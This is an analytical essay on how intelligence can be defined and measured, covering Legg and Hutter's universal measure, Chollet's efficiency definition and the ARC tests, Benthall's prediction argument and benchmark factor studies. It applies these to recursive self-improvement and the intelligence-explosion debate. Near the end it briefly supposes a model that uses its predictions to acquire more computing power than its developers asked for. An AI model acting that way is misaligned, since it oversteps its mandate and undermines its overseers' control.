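In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can give AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, a score close to zero. Their proof uses an environment where the first action AIXI takes leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

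For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. For the agent that does nothing, this machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts and gives no reward after that.

Such contrived machines are hard to rule out. Giving 99.9% of the weight to one environment cuts the weight of all the others to about a thousandth, which is equivalent to making their programs only 10 bits longer, so the rigged machine is not very far from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural and review attempts to define a natural one. One attempt failed mathematically. Another requires the machine to be simple relative to some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard machine.

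Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". The calculation is objective once someone has chosen the reference machine, much as a decathlon has an objective winner once the organizers have published the points table. But mathematics does not determine which machine to choose. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) therefore treats the measure as one member of a large family of weighted sums.

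Leike and Hutter proved that when E contains all computable environments, any agent that does better than another in one environment does worse than it in some other environment. No agent therefore ranks above another under every choice of weights, so ranking a clever agent above a stupid one always depends on a judgment about which environments matter.

### Chollet's definition: efficient learning

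François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, thought that intelligence should not be measured by performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game along with the right response to each, and look up the nearest match whenever it had to act. It would play superbly but have almost no ability to learn anything else. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent because they had to learn the game, but we can't infer this about a machine whose programmers gave it the skill.

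He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the probabilities of different courses of training, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks.

The terms in the fraction are all defined relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training that is new to it, measured on the same scale. If a slow learner needs to see something several times, each time counts. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the program's information that is still missing, given the starting system and the simplest program that handles the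 training examples perfectly.

For example, suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task, with value and skill both set to 1:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| System with built-in knowledge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The systems would do equally well on a test of skill. The third system needed the least practice but gets the lowest score, because it started with 80% of the solution and so had at most 20% left to work out.

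Chollet accepts the kind of subjective choice that was a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition. He calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective", recommends using tasks that matter to people, and rejects the idea of a single absolute scale for all possible minds. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

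Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on shortest programs, which no general method can find. Measuring intelligence in practice by his definition therefore requires a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant.

### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver then has three attempts to draw the exact output for a new input.

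Chollet designed the puzzles to control the denominator of his fraction. They require only knowledge that he thinks people are born with or acquire very early: that objects hold together, that agents pursue goals, and basic counting and geometry. Language and facts about the world don't help. Everyone gets the same few examples for each puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't program in the answers.

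A solver's prior knowledge and experience are harder to control. Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A language model trained on much of the internet has very different priors from a newborn with a sense of objects and number. Its ARC score doesn't show whether it worked out a rule from three examples or had learned a similar one in training.

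In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. By September 2026 models had nearly reached the top score on the original version, according to *PotARCin* (2026). That paper asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related puzzles. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and that year's best competition entry solved 24% of its private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle.

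The third version, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and discover what counts as winning. Leading models scored very low at first, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize foundation figures that ddxgz reports in *gap between human frontier models*.

Later in the year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost as about $19,000 for the semi-private set, whose games the foundation doesn't publish. That set is one of three that together contain 135 games, so the cost was more than $139 per game. Human volunteers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed. The electricity needed to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

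The 99.9% came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. When the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. The same model can therefore score nearly perfectly or clearly below the human standard, depending on the software around it. Higher reasoning effort also saved money in the notes-only setup, where GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scored 38.6% for about $48,000.

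The number of actions is closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency than the cost in dollars, because it measures how much experience of the game a player needed. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

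*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests, found more than a thousandfold difference in efficiency between systems of similar accuracy. A purpose-built system called Tycho completed all of ARC-AGI-3's public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. But its developers could study the public games in advance, and Chollet wanted to prevent systems from gaining skill through that kind of preparation.

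The meaning of a high score has also changed. In 2019, Chollet speculated that a machine matching people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he warned that he might be wrong, as researchers in the 1970s had been about chess. By 2025 he was calling the original version the "most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals. This caution is reasonable, but it supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that such tests measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

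### Chollet's case against an explosion

In 2017, two years before he published his definition, Chollet wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence exists only as part of a situation, including a body, an upbringing and a culture. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argued that no single person can build a machine more intelligent than people, though civilization might over a long time. A single AI would, he thought, be no better placed than a single person to build one more intelligent still. He compared improving the AI's "brain" to speeding up one conveyor belt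 in a factory.

Much of Chollet's conclusion follows from where he locates intelligence, because intelligence that is spread across a civilization can't explode inside one machine. Legg and Hutter locate it in a single agent, and nothing in their definition prevents one agent from building a far better one. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a distinction much like Vinding's, using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the broader ability to solve problems, including with tools. Chollet's essay is mostly about techne, and someone who accepts all its claims about tools can still ask how quickly a machine's cognitive capacity could grow.

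Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, we expect heads again, although sequences with tails next are just as numerous. He gave the example of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

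(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67% chance of heads on the next flip. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always says 73%. A person is more general still, because they can also spot strict alternation between heads and tails, where Laplace's rule would stay near 50%.

Yudkowsky is right about this. Legg and Hutter answer the theorem in the same way, since they don't weight all environments equally, and Chollet accepts in his 2019 paper that the problems that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample. Chollet also sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit. But the coin example only roughly ranks the methods and doesn't show how much better one is than another.

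Yudkowsky objected that needing some experience doesn't imply needing a lot of it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days by playing against itself. He also asked why Chollet's argument doesn't prove that humans can't be far more capable than chimpanzees, who have bodies and environments too. These are good replies to a claim of impossibility, but AlphaGo Zero is a poor model for AI research because a Go program has the exact rules and gets the result of each game quickly, whereas tests of new training methods are slow.

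The results on ARC-AGI-3 slightly favor Yudkowsky's view. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of unfamiliar games than people did, and it made its own tools when it could. In one setup that let it run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. Chollet was right that intelligence depends on tools, but a machine that can write its own software is not held back by a lack of tools in the way a human born before computers would have been. It can't produce chips or power stations the same way, so his point about bottlenecks still applies to them.

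They also disagreed about the record of growth. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems, including science, tend to progress linearly or level off. Yudkowsky pointed out that world GDP has grown exponentially for a long time. That refutes Chollet's general claim, but growth of a few percent a year is much slower than an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had progressed linearly in recent decades and blamed human bureaucracies. This explanation is the weakest part of his reply, because Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips fit at least as well with the explanation that problems are getting harder.

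Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. If research alternated between thinking and waiting for computers, waiting would have to take up only about 2% of the time before the speedup, which is hard to believe. His guess is more plausible if faster thinkers could get by with much smaller experiments, as he assumed. How far thinking can replace experiments is a factual question that we can't settle using either definition of intelligence.

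Chollet therefore failed to show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky said at the start that he was only assessing Chollet's arguments, and he didn't show that an explosion is likely.

### Growth on the two scales

Every score on Legg and Hutter's scale is below 1, so self-improvement could not keep doubling an agent's score. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, which lowers the highest possible score further. A gain of 0.1 means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which is 0.1 more expected reward in the weighted sum over environments. The scale is therefore cardinal as long as the reference machine, which determines the weights, stays the same.

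However, skill at AI research would barely affect an agent's score. If the shortest description of a research laboratory takes 1,000 bits, an agent that went from useless to perfect in that laboratory would gain at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, while the score depends almost entirely on those below 100 bits.

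Under Legg and Hutter's measure, the score can't rise as an agent improves itself, only when a different agent replaces it. The measure treats an agent as a rule that chooses an action for every possible history, including histories in which the agent rewrites its own code, so the agent's score already includes whatever it will gain from the rewriting.

No one can calculate the score, either. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents in a large sample of environments generated from random programs. Legg later worked on this with Joel Veness, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) they acknowledge that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. An approximation could be used to compare simple learning programs, but success in random environments is a very indirect sign that a model can design a better successor.

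Chollet's definition is easier to apply to self-improvement. Intelligence would grow if each system needed less prior knowledge and experience than the last to reach the same skill at new tasks. This growth has a ceiling, at least when a system ends up with the shortest solution to each task. The information in that solution must come from priors or experience, so their sum can't fall much below 1, and generalization difficulty can't exceed 1. But a system that starts out learning slowly could still improve a lot before reaching the ceiling.

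Chollet's framework also helps identify what grows in recursive self-improvement. He counts the procedure that trains a neural network as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product, which has skill but not intelligence. By this definition, self-improvement at an AI company happens when a trained model finds a better way to train models. Suppose each new method needs half as much data as the last to reach a given score on unseen programming problems. After four rounds, the company needs a sixteenth of the data. The growth can therefore be measured by the amount of data needed to reach that score. In some economic models of self-improvement, the quantity that grows is also a form of efficiency.

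But AI could speed up its own development without learning any more efficiently. A model might write millions of practice problems and build the software to train its successor on them. The successor would be more skilled only because it had practiced more, so Chollet would not count the added skill as greater intelligence. If the successor were also better at writing practice problems and training software, however, the next round could still go faster, and Chollet's measure would not capture that speedup.

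Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% within months, which left little room on the test to measure whether progress was accelerating. Capability indexes, which statistically combine results from many benchmarks, are partly a response to this problem. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement. One way would be to give successive models the same computing budget and count how many experiments each needs to improve a training method by a fixed amount.

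## Benthall's proposal: study prediction instead

Broad definitions of intelligence have proved hard to apply, so some writers study a narrower ability that intelligent systems seem to need. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which means anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. The stock market predicts companies' results and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, though their internal workings have almost nothing in common.

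### Why good predictors agree and good steerers may not

Predictions are easy to check, but some ways of scoring them reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is gray, and she earns points equal to the probability she gave to the right answer. She would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points by reporting what she believes, but 0.8 points by claiming to be certain that the sky is blue.

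A logarithmic score solves the problem. A forecaster who gave the right answer a probability *p* loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is nothing for 100%, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25% and an infinite amount for 0%. Honest forecasts do best on average under this score. The losses from separate forecasts also add up to the loss from the combined forecast. Giving 80% to a blue sky and, separately, 90% to dry ground loses 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.47 bits, the same as giving 72% to both together.

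This scale is cardinal because a loss one bit lower always means that the system gave the correct answer twice the probability. But the score depends on which questions are asked. If a system predicts the weather well and the results of AI experiments badly, we again have to choose how much weight to give each.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict. Any system that gets good at predicting the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, gray or black, and never plaid. Systems that are good at steering can still aim for different outcomes. Opposing generals may be equally skilled, and a pineapple pizza is a success for someone who wanted pineapple and a failure for someone who wanted pepperoni.

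They support this distinction with the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who pursues goals without wasting resources acts as if they had probabilities for what will happen and a "utility function" that assigns a value to each outcome. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but it can't show that a utility function is the right one.

Good predictors need plenty of evidence to agree. Two careful forecasters may assign probabilities of 20% and 60% to an unprecedented event, and a single outcome won't show which of them was better. People who disagree about the intelligence explosion are in roughly this position.

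Engineers also can't simply build a predictor that never steers, because even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material behaves also has to steer when designing an experiment, and may find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets.

### Benthall's argument

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) used prediction to argue against Bostrom's account of superintelligence. He complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence in a measurable way. He also observed that an intelligence explosion only requires a machine to excel at the tasks involved in making itself more intelligent.

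He then proposed that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means getting better at predicting things in that field. Hacking, for example, involves predicting how computer networks behave, and manipulation involves predicting how people behave. He reasoned that if prediction strongly resists improvement, no system can cause an intelligence explosion on its own.

In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Benthall takes optimization power to be the system's own effort, which is proportional to its intelligence, plus a constant effort from outsiders. In the simplest case, with intelligence *I* and recalcitrance fixed at 1, this gives

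rate of growth = (I + 1) / 1

The more intelligent the system is, the faster it improves, so growth is exponential. Now suppose recalcitrance also rises with intelligence:

rate of growth = (I + 1) / (0.5 I + 1)

The growth rate is about 1.33 when intelligence is 1, 1.83 when it is 10 and 1.98 when it is 100. It never exceeds 2 per unit of time, because the system's extra effort goes into overcoming extra resistance. Growth therefore becomes almost linear.

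| Time | Intelligence, constant recalcitrance | Intelligence, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 296 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 44,052 | 18.7 |

The equations don't say which case is realistic. To find out, Benthall looks at what limits prediction, which he models with Bayes's rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data *D*, and P(H | D) is its probability afterward. Suppose a laboratory is testing a new training method. A method that works passes each test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 20% of the time. If the prior probability that the method works is 10%, one pass raises it to 31%, and three passes in a row raise it above 80%. If the prior is 50%, a single pass raises it to 80%. A good prior can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed.

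Benthall considers four ways for a system to predict better:

| Route | Limit | Resistance to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating Bayes's rule more accurately | A perfect calculation | Infinite at the limit |
| Calculating it faster | The speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Starting with a better prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the system can't intelligently change its own prior |
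| Getting better data | None | Unknown, because it depends on the system's surroundings |

Benthall concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If those became harder to get as the system improved, its growth would slow. He says the argument isn't decisive but thinks it shifts attention from the people who design algorithms to those who regulate computing hardware and data storage.

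### What Bostrom wrote about recalcitrance

Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance *increasing* in intelligence". In the chapter of *Superintelligence* that introduces the equation, Bostrom says that people often make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. He thinks software copies of human brains might become easier to improve at first, then harder once engineers had fixed the worst inefficiencies. He also says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, provided optimization power rose quickly enough.

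His equation partly supports this last claim. If a system supplies all the effort and recalcitrance rises with the square root of its intelligence, growth keeps accelerating, though not exponentially. In Benthall's example, recalcitrance eventually rises in proportion to intelligence, which is the borderline between growth that accelerates and growth that slows.

Benthall's complaint is more justified when applied to Bostrom's calculations, which cover only constant and falling recalcitrance. In the falling case, a team's steady effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months until the system contributes as much effort as the team. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the calculated capacity becomes infinite 18 months after the system's effort matches the team's. Bostrom says that physical limits would prevent this. The calculation assumes that recalcitrance halves whenever capacity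 doubles. That follows only if past effort was steady, which Thorstad disputes.

Bostrom also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. A machine that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks, and its owners could buy more computers for it. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, a participant asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet while learning to read. This is roughly what happened with language models, which developers trained on much of the internet, using enormous amounts of hardware, long before the models could do research. The participant concluded that the case for fast growth had to rest on a huge increase in optimization power instead.

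### Distant limits and better priors

A limit doesn't slow growth much until a system gets close to it. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and would grow exponentially, but resistance rises smoothly and becomes infinite at one million. The system takes only about 5% longer to reach half a million than it would with no limit. Benthall shows that accuracy and speed have limits, but gives no reason to think that AI systems are near them.

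The limits on accuracy are probably far away. Applying Bayes's rule exactly to every plausible hypothesis would take much more computing power than anyone has, so practical systems use shortcuts, and there may be much better ones. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same hardware. Finding a name in a list of a million can take a million comparisons if the list is unsorted, but only about 20 if it is sorted.

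Benthall's claim that a system can't improve its prior is true by definition. He uses "prior" to mean whatever a system believes that it hasn't learned from data, so the system has no evidence with which to improve it. But one system's conclusions can become the next system's prior. A laboratory that has tested hundreds of training methods may know that about half of the methods similar to its latest idea worked. That 50% success rate is a conclusion from past experiments and a prior for interpreting the next one.

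AI companies do something similar when they use experimental results to choose an architecture or training procedure. The new model starts with assumptions that suit its task better, such as a tendency to look for certain kinds of patterns, so it learns more from the same examples. Benthall could count this as an improvement in data rather than in the prior. But then the infinite resistance he assigns to the prior would not block Good's process, in which each machine designs a successor, because the successor can benefit from everything its designer learned.

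A better prior can't fully replace observation. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out that a prior favoring simple explanations only changes the probabilities a system assigns to explanations. It may lead the system to the right explanation sooner, but it doesn't provide new observations of the particular world the system is in.

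### Data that a system makes for itself

Benthall says that a system can't collect data entirely on its own because it has to interact with whatever it is studying. That is true of astronomy. But a computer with the rules of chess can produce any number of games, and a computer with a proof checker can check which of its proofs are valid.

By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't increase the information it contains about something outside the computer. This theorem seems to support Benthall. Zenil and colleagues accept it but show why it implies little about what a system with limited computing power can learn. A file that lists 1,024 boxes and marks the one with a prize contains 10 bits of information about where the prize is. A program that has read only half the file has 5.5 of those bits on average. Reading the rest adds no information to the file, but the program then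 knows where the prize is.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a limited learner can extract from computer-generated data. They define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure, as opposed to noise, that a learner with a given computing budget can extract. In one experiment, they applied a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

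With rule 15, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because its output looked like noise to them. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power. All three rules are equally short, and a learner with unlimited computing power could have run them, but for a limited learner, only rule 54 generated data that stayed useful.

Finzi and colleagues also give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. They warn that epiplexity measures only how much structure a learner finds, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 without getting any better at designing AI.

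Self-generated data is useless if a model only learns to imitate it. Zenil and colleagues show this with the usual measure of error in training. If a successor *R* learns from unlimited samples of its predecessor *Q*, its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the predecessor's output, and D(Q‖R) is the extra loss when the successor differs from the predecessor. The extra loss is never negative and is zero only when the successor is an exact copy, so perfect training produces no improvement.

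With limited samples, the successor can get worse. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and each successor copies the proportions in 100 samples from the previous model. The proportions shift by chance from one model to the next, and these shifts accumulate. The chance that two randomly chosen answers differ starts at 50% and falls to about 18% on average after 100 generations. Researchers call severe losses of this kind "model collapse". *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training on new synthetic data can overwrite what a model needs for its older skills.

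A small amount of outside data can prevent this. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes its own output with correct outside data in each round. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds, when the outside share is also about 1%. But if the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. These calculations leave out sampling noise. With noise, the number of samples must also grow fast enough for the error to disappear.

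The outside correction can come from the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement of how fast a program runs, as well as from data that people wrote. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where a system can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. Lean's role in the Riemann proof is an example of the strongest kind of check. Most of the papers were only months old, and the survey could cover only what AI companies had published about their own methods.

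Without a reliable check, a system can become more confident in its mistakes. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) distinguishes self-play methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct from those that run a program to get the answer. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, voting can't correct it and training on the result will make it more common, but running the program would reveal it. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends automatic checking to long tasks by using software environments in which the final state can be compared with a reference. It needs no human-written training tasks or demonstrations.

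A good check still doesn't guarantee that improvement will continue. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which one model writes programming puzzles and learns to solve them. In some puzzles, the model gets a program and an input and has to work out the output. In others, it has to find the input that leads to a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

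Over repeated rounds, the amount the model could learn from its own puzzles fluctuated wildly instead of rising. The model also got worse at solving puzzles, and the ones it wrote became repetitive. Similar systems have drifted toward trivial tasks, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. In another experiment, stronger models wrote puzzles that solvers could learn more from. Larger solvers also learned more, but only up to a point, perhaps because they began to memorize the answers.

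Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires more computing capacity, new information from outside, and puzzle writing and checking that keep up with solving. The first two requirements fit Benthall's emphasis on hardware and data. But their experiments were small, and they say that epiplexity, which they used to measure learning, hasn't yet been widely validated. The results are better evidence about why simple self-play loops stall than about what an AI company with a large research program could achieve.

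AI research mostly studies software, so a system with enough chips can test a training method inside the data center and learn something from the result that it couldn't have found by rereading its own output. As Zenil and colleagues put it, a system can be autonomous without being isolated. Benthall's argument is strongest against a system with no access to anything outside itself, but companies aren't building that kind of system.

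Benthall's point about hardware holds up better, because testing a method for very large models may require training one, and the system may have to compete with customers for chips. If each improvement requires larger experiments than the last, recalcitrance could rise even as the system gets better at interpreting the results.

### What prediction leaves out

Benthall was probably right that a generally capable system has to be good at prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They considered agents that pursue goals with many stages, such as a robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. They could work out what an agent's choices between two alternatives implied about the effects of its actions.

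If the true probability that an action has a certain effect is *P*, their method recovers it with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of stages in the goals, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For example, an action might work half the time, and an agent might always be at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals with up to 101 stages, its choices are enough to estimate the action's chance of success to within 10 percentage points. With 10,001 stages, the error is at most 1 point.

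Agents that only care about the immediate result don't need such a model, because they have to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can only partly observe their environment.

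The proof doesn't work in reverse, because a system can have a perfect model without being able to use it to choose good actions. A chess program can use the rules to predict exactly what the board will look like after any move, and still choose its moves at random. It could reach grandmaster strength without getting any better at that kind of prediction. Choosing a good move could also be described as predicting which moves lead to victory, but that prediction requires a goal and a search through possible moves, as well as the rules.

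Researchers who test AI systems' models of their surroundings therefore often measure planning separately from prediction. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports both how closely a model's predictions match what happens next and whether they help an agent complete its tasks. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test in which people and AI systems explore small grid worlds without any reward. They must then predict hidden parts of what happens, notice changes in the rules and plan how to reach a goal.

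"World model" also has some of the vagueness that made people want to avoid "intelligence". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for systems that predict the effects of actions, for video generators and for learned simulators, among other things. A system that generates a realistic video of a factory may be unable to predict what would happen if someone closed a valve.

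For recursive self-improvement, a laboratory could ask successive models to predict the results of training experiments before it runs them, and measure each model's loss in bits on the same set of questions. This measure would have a unit and a clear connection to AI research. The loss on a fixed set of questions can't fall below the limit set by randomness in the results, so the laboratory would eventually need harder questions and a way to compare them with the old ones.

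The score wouldn't measure whether a model could think of an experiment worth running. Chen and colleagues call choosing what deserves evaluation a separate problem from evaluating it, and this problem still keeps people involved in AI research. A model might forecast the results of every proposed experiment well but never propose a good one, while a poor forecaster might find a better training method by trying ten thousand variations that each take little compute. Two models with identical scores could also use their predictions for different ends, one to improve the training method its developers asked about and the other to acquire more computing power.

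## Capability indexes: one number from many tests

A score for forecasting experiments measures one ability, but people who follow AI usually want to know how capable a model is overall. The common approach is to combine the model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Any set of test results can be averaged, but whether the average measures a single quantity depends partly on how the results vary together.

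### From correlations to a general factor

Suppose a researcher gives many models a coding test, a mathematics test and a reading test, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between the scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect increasing linear relationship between two sets of scores, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These results could arise in at least two ways.

| Test | One general ability | Three separate skills |
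|---|---|---|
| Coding | General ability + a knack for coding | Skill A + skill B |
| Mathematics | General ability + a knack for mathematics | Skill B + skill C |
| Reading | General ability + a knack for reading | Skill A + skill C |

In both columns, any two tests share half their ingredients. If every ingredient varies independently and by the same amount, every correlation is therefore 0.5. A statistician would find the same general factor in both columns, accounting for half the variance in scores. But in the right-hand column, no skill affects all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this possibility in 1916 against Charles Spearman, who had proposed general intelligence in 1904 to explain why scores on mental tests correlate.

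The difference matters for self-improvement because improving general ability would raise all three scores, while improving skill A would leave the mathematics score unchanged.

A factor also describes differences within a population, so it can change when the population does. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but among adults the correlation is weak. AI models resemble the children because companies design each new model to beat its predecessors at nearly everything. The research organization Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for this reason. If every model lacks some ability, the scores for it don't vary, so a factor analysis can't detect it.

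### What the factor studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors: comprehension (explaining 33% of the variance), next-word prediction (31%) and reasoning (17%). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict the next word worse, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

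A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found one dominant general factor. The study started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates and withdrawn models, leaving 591. Their scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

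Ilić and Gignac had expected the scores to fall into four groups that psychologists find in people: reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The scores didn't fit that pattern. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined knowledge and reading. So even when test scores from both people and AI models yield a general factor, the narrower abilities may divide differently.

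Nine of the 12 tests also came from one multiple-choice exam, and two history tests correlated at 0.97, so similar questions may explain part of the 66%. None of the tests covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence", and they left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model learned in training.

The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between three factors and one as a sign that such results depend on which models and tests researchers happen to sample. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. If 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, some weighted sum of the scores must capture at least

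(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 ≈ 58%

of the variance. Statisticians call the best such sum the first principal component. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the shared variance among several factors and lets those factors correlate. Comprehension and reasoning, for example, correlated at 0.51. Their data would probably have shown a strong general dimension if they had looked for one.

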